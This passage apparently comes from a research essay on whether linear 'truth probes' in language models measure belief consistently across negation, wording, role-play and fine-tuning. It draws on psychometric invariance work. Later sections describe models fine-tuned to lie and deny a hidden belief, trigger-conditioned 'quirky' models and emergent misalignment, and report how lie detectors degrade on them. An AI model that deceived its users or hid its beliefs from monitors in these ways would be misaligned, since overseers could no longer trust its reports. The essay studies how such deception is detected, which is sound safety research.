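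Probing researchers can get around this more easily than survey researchers, because they choose the statements. If they use facts the model is almost certain to know, they can hold belief roughly constant across contexts. They should check that the model does know them. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 200 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of facts, and it produced the right answer for only 64. (It may have known more, since it had just eight tokens in which to answer.)

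### What subtracting the average does

CCS and its relatives subtract each group's average activation before fitting. This removes the intercept, which sounds like a cure for scalar differences. But it also subtracts the group's average belief:

centred score = loading × (belief − average belief in the group) + error

Suppose the loading is 1, and the model accepts every true statement (+1) and rejects every false one (−1). If a share p of the statements is true, the average belief is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

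| Share true | Average subtracted | True statements land at | False statements land at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | – |

The model is equally sure of a true statement in the first two groups, but the centred scores are 1 and 0.2. Subtracting each group's mean has replaced the original difference in intercepts with one that depends on which other statements are in the group. With an error of standard deviation 0.5, about 2% of the true statements in the balanced group would fall below zero, compared with 34% in the group that is 90% true. Subtracting the mean also makes every group's average score zero, so we can't use the centred scores to tell whether the model accepts more statements about medicine than about history.

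Many implementations, including the one Farquhar and colleagues describe, then divide by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this is 1 for the balanced group and 0.6 for the other, where true statements would end up at +0.33 and false ones at −3. The gap between accepted and rejected statements is now 2 in the balanced group and 3.33 in the other, so the loadings differ too.

In CCS the groups are the Yes texts and the No texts. If "Yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, the truth direction gives most pairs scores of +0.2 and −0.2. These scores are opposite but unconfident, so the confidence loss pushes CCS towards some other direction, which may be part of why CCS can fail on imbalanced data. Cluster normalisation also needs a balance of Yes and No as right answers, within every cluster.

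The same algebra limits what Burns and colleagues' transfer results can show. Centring each dataset separately removes differences in intercept, and choosing the orientation separately, as they may have done, removes differences in the loading's sign. High accuracy on a new dataset would then show only that the loading stayed large compared with the error.

### "Not" and the second direction

Researchers have studied negation more than any other context. Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes, trained on mostly affirmative statements, were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts and 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts. Complete reversal would have given 17% to 19%, so the loading seems to have become weakly negative, or negative for only some of the facts. Adding some negated statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and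 60%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions, which they found using labels. One is a general truth direction, G. The other, P, is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. If truth is +1 or −1 and polarity is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

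truth × G + truth × polarity × P

For affirmative sentences this equals truth × (G + P), and for negated ones truth × (G − P). A supervised probe that sees only affirmative sentences will therefore tend to point along G + P. Its loading on negated sentences is then

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe works on negated sentences if G is longer than P, falls to chance if they are equally long, and reverses if P is longer.

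P, which is truth times polarity, is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not", or perhaps just whether "Paris" and "France" belong together. A probe that follows P could classify every affirmative statement correctly without measuring belief in any of them.

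Vicidomini found that a truth direction taken from affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly reversed on negated ones, with an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated statements. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If they are equally long, the polarity component P must be about 1.6 times as long as the general component G. The general direction, built with labels for truth and polarity, had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements, so a direction that separates true from false negated statements exists.

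A label-free method may not find G, the direction that separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated. Vicidomini also took pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one activation from the other, and looked for the direction along which these differences were largest. This requires knowing that exactly one sentence in each pair is true, but not which one. When affirmative and negated pairs were mixed together, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.157 with G and 0.959 with P, the direction that reverses under negation. This is expected because the differences are proportional to G + P for affirmative pairs and G − P for negated pairs. If G and P are at right angles and the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average squared difference along each direction is proportional to that direction's squared length,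 so the method picks the longer one.

Contrast pairs made by adding "not" should avoid this mistake. "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" differ in both truth and polarity, so truth times polarity is the same for both. P therefore gives them equal scores, which the consistency loss penalises. But such pairs also differ in whether they contain "not", and Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes detected that difference instead, despite the centring.

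The relative lengths of P and G depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained supervised probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On negated versions, the probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and G for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and after that G accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture, which came from layer 12, describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

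This affects how we should read *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which attributes failures on negation to the models rather than the probes. Supervised probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. More capable models seemed to have more consistent directions. But the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as transfer and took its Llama-3.1-8B activations from layers 12 and 13, where G and P are about equally long. We would expect results there to be near chance and to vary by topic. A later layer might have made the same model look more consistent.

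In the same study, supervised probes trained on single statements beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B on every topic, although "or" was noticeably harder on three. As a control, replacing the model's weights with random ones reduced the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the direction themselves. The control doesn't show what the direction tracks, because a direction for "Paris and France belong together" would also disappear if the weights were random.

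Researchers can check for this sort of failure without labels. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* fits CCS to statements about social groups and their opposites, with "Yes" or "No" after each, and calculates

contradiction index = (Yes score of A × Yes score of its opposite) + (No score of A × No score of its opposite)

The index is 0.82 if a probe ignores "not" and gives both statements 0.9 for Yes and 0.1 for No, and 0.18 if it reverses the scores for the opposite statement. A high value would therefore show that the probe follows P. A low value is weaker evidence, since a probe for pleasantness would also reverse its scores for many of these statements.

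### Typos, odd word order and paraphrases

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements but tried to preserve their meaning or, with negation, to reverse it exactly. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then measured each version's perplexity, which is higher the less probable the model finds the text. For the one model family with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how rare similar word sequences were in that data.

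Haller and colleagues trained new supervised probes on each altered dataset instead of reusing the old ones. A reused probe can fail just because its direction is wrong for the altered data, whereas retraining can find a better direction. On simple statements about cities, animals and similar subjects, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell steadily as perplexity rose. The pattern held for all four model families and all four datasets, and larger Llama models were, if anything, less robust.

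Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle, which goes a little too far. The model may have failed to understand the altered sentence, in which case belief in the statement was not held constant. The probability the model assigned to "true" also got worse, somewhat faster than the probes did, which is what we would expect if the model had formed a weaker opinion or none. Under either interpretation, the result counts against label-free methods, because if a linear probe trained on labels can't separate true from false in some wording, one trained without them is unlikely to.

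Zolfaghari (2026) reports a larger failure in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained supervised probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of a separate set of questions. This was true whether the paraphrase changed a few words, restructured the sentence, or translated it into another language and back.

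I would not give this result much weight as evidence about belief. The probes distinguish two copies of a model, and the same kind of probe could distinguish copies trained on random data with no difference in honesty. The result is also hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. In four of the five models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on MMLU, a set of exam questions that differ from the training questions in both wording and subject. Probes that transfer this well shouldn't fall almost to chance when a few words change, so something about how the paraphrase test was set up may be responsible.

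### Subjects, tasks and templates

A direction may also represent belief about one subject but not another. Vicidomini compared the single direction, found without using labels within pairs, with a supervised probe that could use the whole activation.

| Statements | Single direction (AUROC) | Supervised probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
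| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini attributes the large gap in the last row to the direction of truth varying with the material, so that no single direction fits all of it well. That is plausible, but a single direction might also do badly on TruthfulQA alone.

Robustness to rewording also varies by subject matter. In Haller and colleagues' experiments, it was higher for questions about marketing and sociology than for questions about history, and the amount of training text on each topic didn't explain the difference.

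A probe's accuracy can depend more on the task than on the subject. Poulis and colleagues kept to cities but made the statements harder. Supervised probes trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. Probes trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether the count was right that the first probes missed. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting, which may be why it uses different directions for the two kinds of statement.

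*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised probes transferred better between tasks when trained on a varied set of more than 40 datasets instead of one.

Changing the prompt template can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one, so a probe from one template would have a loading near zero in the other. But the directions from several differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the large change seems to come from whether the prompt asks for a judgement at all. A probe trained on one-step sums also ranked simple facts slightly better when the prompts contained an instruction (an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.96). This gives researchers a practical reason to include a question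 in every prompt, provided they don't then apply the probe to text that lacks one.

Punctuation and preceding text can matter too. Vicidomini found that without a full stop after the statement, the last token is the answer word. The AUROC then averaged 0.534 across six models before the first layer had computed anything, so part of the score came from the identity of the word. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions respond to irrelevant sentences placed before a statement.

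Farquhar and colleagues ran the main test of templates for label-free probes on Chinchilla. An instruction to avoid common myths improved accuracy whether or not the prompt addressed it to a Professor Smith, so the gain didn't depend on having a character in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't be sensitive to such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose a template. But they fitted new probes to each template, so the test doesn't show whether one fixed probe would score equal beliefs equally across templates.

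### Using a probe that is only partly invariant

Full invariance is rare in psychology, and researchers often accept partial invariance. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* compared parents' and teenagers' answers to the same questionnaire after letting the intercepts of some items differ between the two groups. It cites advice that two items with equal intercepts are enough to compare averages fairly, and a simulation in which comparisons stayed unbiased with up to 80% of items not invariant.

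With a probe, the invariant items would be anchor statements, simple facts that the model clearly knows in every context. Researchers would score equal numbers of true and false anchors in each context and use them to put the other scores on a common scale:

corrected score = (score − midpoint of the anchors) / (half the gap between true and false anchors)

In the legal wording of the first example, true anchors average 2.5 and false ones 0.5. Subtracting the midpoint, 1.5, and dividing by half the gap, 1, turns a score of 2.5 into 1, the same as in plain English. For negated sentences, true anchors average −0.8 and false ones 0.8, so half the gap is −0.8, and dividing by it also corrects the reversed sign. Unlike subtracting the group's average, this method works whatever share of the remaining statements is true.

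The correction needs labels, but only for undisputed facts. Its weak point is the assumption that other statements behave like the anchors. Anchors about the locations of single cities would not have revealed that a probe would fail on counting cities. Researchers should therefore use several kinds of anchor and check that they give similar midpoints and gaps. The correction also magnifies the error when the loading is small, by a factor of ten for a loading of 0.1.

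Without good anchors, the level of invariance limits what we can conclude. If the loadings are equal across languages but the intercepts are not, we can say that the model is surer of one French statement than of another, and compare that difference with a difference in English. But we can't say that it is surer of a French statement than of an English one, or use the same cut-off for "the model believes this" in both languages. If only the sign of the loading is stable, we can do no more than rank statements within each context.

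### A bad probe, or no single direction?

Sühr and colleagues note that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. For probes, the obvious way to find out which is to look for another direction that works in both contexts. The affirmative direction ranked negated statements in reverse, but Vicidomini's general direction ranked them well. The affirmative probe was therefore flawed, and the model did not necessarily lack a shared representation of truth.

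But a shared direction is fairly easy to find, because someone with enough labels could assemble a "universal" truth direction from unrelated parts. If two directions of length 1 each work in their own context and have a cosine of c between them, their sum has a loading of 1 + c in both contexts before rescaling. This is positive unless the two directions are exact opposites. At Vicidomini's cosine of −0.415, the loading is 0.585. With 25 contexts whose directions are all at right angles, the sum still has a positive loading in every context, but after rescaling to length 1 the loading is only a fifth of what each context's own direction achieves.

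A reader of an online summary of *Truth is Universal* similarly asked whether the general direction might combine other features, such as one that reverses for French text. The reply was that this was possible, but that a probe trained only on simple statements also worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies. On realistic lies it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This is the right kind of evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect a direction assembled from the training contexts to work in new ones. A convincing test would exclude whole languages, tasks and templates from training, and report both the size of the loading and the AUROC for each.

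If no shared direction passes such a test but each context has its own direction that works, the model may represent truth in several separate ways. The counting results are some evidence for this but don't settle it, because Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task. If no direction works even within a context, the explanation depends on whether the model can do the task. Poor answers would suggest that the model has no belief to find, while good answers would suggest that it has a belief that a linear probe at the last token can't detect.

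A single direction also requires "false" to be the exact opposite of "true". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained separate supervised probes for "true" and "false" in 16 models. The two directions were not exact opposites, and were less opposed for the probe that generalised better. On this evidence, a low score on a truth direction could mean either that the model believes the statement is false or that it has no belief about it. CCS would hide this difference because it pushes every answer towards true or false.

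Measurement invariance is harder to assess with label-free methods because nothing in the fitting procedure favours a direction that works the same way across contexts. A researcher could fit separate probes to French and English statements and compare them, but if the probes disagreed, finding out which had failed would require statements already known to be true or false.

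## Has the belief changed or the instrument?

A probe's score for the same claim can change within a single conversation. Suppose a truth probe gives "This model has conscious experiences" a low score at the start and a high one twenty messages later. The conversation may have changed the model's belief, or the model may now represent the view of a character it is playing, regardless of its own belief. The direction may also no longer mean the same thing, in which case we can't compare the two scores, even though the same formula produced both.

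### When people change their standards

Psychologists met this problem when people's standards changed between two questionnaires. They call it response shift, a term that Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace to a 1979 paper by Howard and colleagues about a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that the programme had changed the standard by which participants judged themselves. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again at the end, so that both ratings use the later standard.

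A dialogue in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* shows the arithmetic. A patient called Bill rated his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the first rating should have been 6. His score improved by 3 points, but by his later standard the pain improved by only 1, and the other 2 came from the change of standard. (The then-test relies on memory, so a faulty memory could produce the same numbers.)

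Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any case where a change in the construct doesn't fully explain the change in the score. Bill recalibrated his scale, but people can also come to weigh the parts of an attribute differently or to understand the attribute differently. A direction that tracked the model's belief in one context and a character's opinion in another would resemble this last case.

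A then-test is easier to run on a model than on a person, because researchers can recompute the earlier activations exactly. They can fit a second probe in the later context and apply it to both sets of activations. If the two probes give different values for how far a score moved, the measured change depends on which probe is used.

### Why something has to stay fixed

Most psychologists use anchor items instead of memory. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why some such assumption is unavoidable. In their model, the log odds that a person endorses an item are

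a × trait + d + δ

where a is the item's sensitivity, d is how readily people endorse it, and δ is any extra shift for that item in the second of two groups. If we add c to everyone's trait in the second group and subtract a × c from each δ, every predicted answer stays the same. More data can't tell us which version is right.

Their example has five items, each with a sensitivity of 1. The first three work identically in both groups, and the last two have shifted. A researcher who wrongly takes item 5 as the anchor gets the values in the second row.

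| Anchor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's average trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | As it is |
| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |

Both rows fit the answers equally well. The researcher could instead choose the version with the smallest total shift, but that version is correct here only because most items really did stay fixed.

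Anchors can change a study's substantive conclusion. Political scientists often measure authoritarianism with four questions about child-rearing, on which Black Americans score higher than White Americans. When Zheng (2026) used the more stable questions as anchors in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

The same problem arises in experiments if the treatment affects how people answer as well as the attribute being measured. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, compare this to measuring the control group in miles and the treatment group in kilometres. They test for it by checking whether a model with separate measurement parameters for each group fits better than one with shared parameters. In an experiment on attitudes to immigrants, this test was inconclusive (p = 0.171). For a belief probe,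 the conversation is the treatment and an empty prompt is the control.

### Answers that swap places during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed truth directions through whole conversations, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Their probes were supervised, except in one test of CCS.

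They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which balanced the set. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that no conversation should affect. Relevant questions concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The researchers added each question to the conversation as a contrast pair and recorded the activation of the answer token. They trained logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and summarised its performance with a margin:

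margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

A question whose correct answer scores 3 and whose incorrect answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap, the question subtracts 5. A negative margin means the probe, on the whole, ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. A shift that affects both scores equally cancels out, which is useful because all answers drifted somewhat towards the false end in one of the conversations.

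In the simplest test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example exchanges then show the model complying, such as by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The instruction alone greatly weakened the probe's separation of correct from incorrect answers, and the examples reversed it. A direction for ethics also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the first direction had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, much like Jayabahu's probe fitted on ally trials. They therefore retrained the probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelled by truth. This rules out a direction that tracks the answer the prompt asks for on opposite day, but not one that tracks a character's view in other settings.

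They tested the retrained probe on two conversations that Gemma had not written, replayed as if it had. One was a published discussion of a model's own consciousness. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for relevant questions became negative. Gemma's own answers changed as well:

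| Questions | Correct, empty prompt | Correct, opposite day | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers also repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, instead of supplying another model's. The relevant questions reversed in much the same way. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

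Two further experiments suggest that the role matters more than the topic. In one, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores swing depending on which side the model is playing. In the other, the model writes a story at the user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from playing a role rather than from a deeper change in what the model knows or believes.

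They also tried steering, adding a direction to the activations to change the output. They used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer. In an empty prompt, it made Gemma more likely to answer Yes. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma less likely to answer Yes to questions about chakras. Its effect on questions about consciousness was much the same with and without the consciousness conversation. A direction's effect on the output can therefore depend on the point in the conversation, but this experiment did not test the directions that the truth probes use.

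### What the generic questions anchor

The generic questions can serve as anchors. With belief coded as +1 or −1 and a loading of 1, as in the earlier examples, each question the model gets right adds 2 to the margin. Several different changes could happen during a conversation:

| What changed | Margin per generic question | Margin per relevant question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The loading reversed for every question | −2 | −2 |
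| The model changed its belief about the topic | 2 | −2 |
| The direction began to follow a character who is wrong about the topic | 2 | −2 |
| The loading reversed for this topic only | 2 | −2 |

The observed pattern, with stable generic questions and reversed relevant ones, rules out the second row but fits all of the last three.

The assumption that the generic questions stay fixed is reasonable for the science questions, because a conversation about chakras gives no reason to change one's mind about sound in a vacuum, and Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. It is less reasonable for questions about the model's identity, which Lampinen and colleagues also class as generic, when the model calls itself a god in the conversation. The researchers also chose the layer partly by how well probes classified generic questions after the same conversations, which would favour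 layers where those questions looked stable. But the relevant questions scored below the generic ones in every layer where the probe worked, so this choice can't explain the whole pattern.

Medical researchers often see only the relevant questionnaire items shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) describes patients whose pain ratings fall more than their ratings of other physical symptoms. The statistical result is the same whether the patients got used to the pain or a drug relieved it. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from 5,313 patients in 24 trials of common antidepressants. The standard deviation of the drugs' effects across items was nearly as large as the average effect,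 and the effects were largest on a core group of symptoms that includes low mood and guilt. In the statistical model, an effect on one symptom is identical to a bias that the drug introduces into that item, so researchers can tell them apart only if they know what the drug does.

Anchor questions closer to the topic would help when testing a probe. For example, a believer in chakras and a sceptic would both agree that the word comes from Sanskrit. If questions like this kept a positive margin while questions about the power of chakras reversed, the loading probably wouldn't have reversed for the whole topic. The reversal could still reflect the model's belief or the character's view.

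In two of the experiments, the margin on the generic questions changed. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the model was being evaluated, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The relevant margin moved most of the way back but did not become positive. The generic margin unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still got 94.8% of the generic questions right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that self-criticism may have made the model less confident, but a weaker loading would produce the same result.

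In the other case, the researchers ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of the held-out generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, these probes were often worse than chance even on generic questions, while Gemma answered most of those questions correctly. This suggests that the instrument failed. The failure would have been hard to notice without labels, because reversing a CCS probe's answers leaves its corrected loss unchanged.

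### Models that play historical figures

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses supervised probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to compare several ways of giving a model a character. The fifteen characters are ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe should score both sets low if it tracks truth, but score the first set higher if it tracks the character's view.

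The two lightest methods do not change the model's weights. One describes the character in a system prompt, and the other supplies up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the character. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 300 answers given in character, and used Open Character Training, a longer process that trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material (here mainly bad medical advice) makes a model misbehave much more widely.

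To compare scores across models, they set the average false statement to 0 and the average true statement to 1. They also had each model assert a falsehood, then challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood. On Llama, the results were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
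| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For emergent misalignment, probe scores rose for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators. In the behavioural tests, the model defended falsehoods at high rates in all thirteen categories, including simple factual controls whose probe scores hardly changed. Those rates therefore seem to reflect a general reluctance to back down more than new beliefs.

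With system prompts, the model took on the character's identity in every response tested, but the character's false beliefs stayed close to other falsehoods on the probe's scale. Scores for every kind of statement fell, but scores for falsehoods the character would accept fell least, so the probe did respond a little to the character's view. At layer 30, scores for simple timeless truths fell by 2.38 points and scores for glaring falsehoods by 1.99. Because these two anchors fell by similar amounts, most of the fall looks like a change in the probe's intercept. Without them, we might conclude that playing Darwin makes a model doubt nearly everything.

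The researchers trained the probe on plain text but applied it to statements inside a chat, so they checked whether it still separated true statements from false ones there. It did at layer 56 of Llama (AUROC 0.92) and layer 24 of Qwen (0.99), but it performed at chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. The main comparison of characters therefore uses layer 56. Several secondary results are harder to interpret because they come from layer 30, including the shifts just described and the correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defends it. The check also covered only the chat format, so it doesn't show that the probe works equally well while the model is in character.

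Another test was whether the model has a separate direction for what people of the character's era believed. A probe trained to separate falsehoods the characters would accept from those they would reject was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The two probes therefore use different directions, but their scores could still be correlated if activations tend to vary along both together. The second direction might also track whether a sentence sounds like an old scientific theory, rather than what anyone believed.

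When training changes a model's weights, the truth direction may rotate. Probes fitted before and after ordinary fine-tuning in character had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, compared with 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training. The researchers compared scores from the old and new probes, which resembles a then-test. After emergent misalignment, scores for denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.29 with the new probe and by 0.48 with the old probe and scale, so rotation alone doesn't explain the rise.

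For Open Character Training, the choice of instrument mattered much more. The researchers measured how far the falsehoods a character would accept rose relative to those it would reject:

| Direction | Scale set on | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | Original model | 0.04 |
| Original model's | Trained model | 0.39 |
| Trained model's | Trained model | 0.20 |

The first two rows use the same direction and differ only in the anchors. If the two kinds of falsehood scored about the same before training, the gap between true and false statements along the old direction must have shrunk to roughly a tenth of its former size. Dividing by such a small gap magnifies errors as well as beliefs. The sign of the result is fairly secure, because it was positive for all fifteen characters with the new anchors, but its size is uncertain.

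The researchers use "belief" as shorthand for the probe and behavioural results together. They acknowledge that a probe trained on plain facts may measure some other property when applied to plausible but outdated theories.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Suppose a conversation turns to the invented mayor Ann Cole, and the probe's score for "Cole is the mayor of Harwick" falls. We can test the three interpretations by changing who is speaking, asking the model for a decision outside the role, and rechecking the probe on undisputed facts.

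| Test | If the belief changed | If the score follows a character | If the direction changed its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, out of character, to address a letter to the mayor | It no longer writes to Cole | It still writes to Cole | It still writes to Cole |
| Switch to a character who supports Cole, without adding evidence | Score stays low | Score rises | No particular change |
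| Score settled facts that the character accepts | Margin holds | Margin holds | Margin shrinks or reverses, though the model still answers correctly |
| Refit the probe on settled facts in the new context | Cole's score stays low | Cole's score probably stays low | Cole's score returns to its old level |

The letter gives the clearest evidence of a changed belief, provided the model has really left the role. A score that follows the speaker without any new evidence suggests that the probe is tracking the character's view. If the probe fails on settled facts that the model still gets right, as in the CCS runs, that suggests the instrument has changed.

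The argument between two copies of a model comes closest to the second test. The swings in the probe's readings are hard to explain as lasting changes of belief, but each side's arguments might briefly persuade the model. Giving the model the same arguments in a document, without a role to play, would help separate persuasion from role-play. The readings would also swing if the loading reversed whenever one side spoke, but then the readings for facts about consciousness that both sides accept should swing too.

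## Models whose beliefs have been set by training

A change in a probe's score would be much easier to interpret if we already knew what the model believed. Psychologists use such knowledge in known-groups validation, where they give a new test to groups that they know from another source differ on the attribute. For example, a new anxiety scale should give higher scores to people in treatment for panic attacks than to the general public. Comparing churchgoers with people who did not attend was a test of this kind. The method depends on the quality of the outside knowledge. If the clinic had picked its patients using the new scale, a difference between the groups would be guaranteed.

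Researchers can't look up what a model believes, so they try to set its beliefs by fine-tuning (training an existing model further). They can train one copy to say something false while, they hope, still believing the truth, and another copy to believe the falsehood. The two copies may give identical answers, but a belief probe should score the false claim low in the first copy and high in the second.

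### How would anyone know that the training worked?

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to give a particular answer to a particular question without holding any belief about it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. They conclude that establishing what a fine-tuned model believes is about as hard as establishing what an ordinary model believes.

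Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular, because showing that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases in which there is some evidence of the belief. At best, they can make that evidence appear somewhere the probe isn't applied.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. They trained one to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. In its reasoning, the model writes that it knows the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "je suis allée". The translation is better evidence than the reasoning, because the training examples included reasoning text and the model could have learned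 to write "I know" by imitating it. Across a range of new tasks like this one, the models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption 60% of the time when built from the older Qwen and 78% when built from the newer one.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a probe fails on such a model, the probe may be bad or the model may have no hidden belief to find.

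Supervised lie detectors did much worse on the 13 new models than on models prompted to lie. One probe, trained on activations from honest and deceptive prompts, fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Another, which uses the activation when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Their AUROCs fell less, both to 0.75, so a misplaced cut-off caused part of the drop. A second language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

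Newer probes do better on models with hidden goals. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 across eight such models, though it detected only 40% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. The models' self-reports did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies detected, so the probe may have added little to asking the models directly.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

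The best-known test of this kind that included label-free probes is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on each of twelve tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and contained a systematic mistake when the name Bob appeared. For instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of a sum, so he accepts 22 + 59 = 91.

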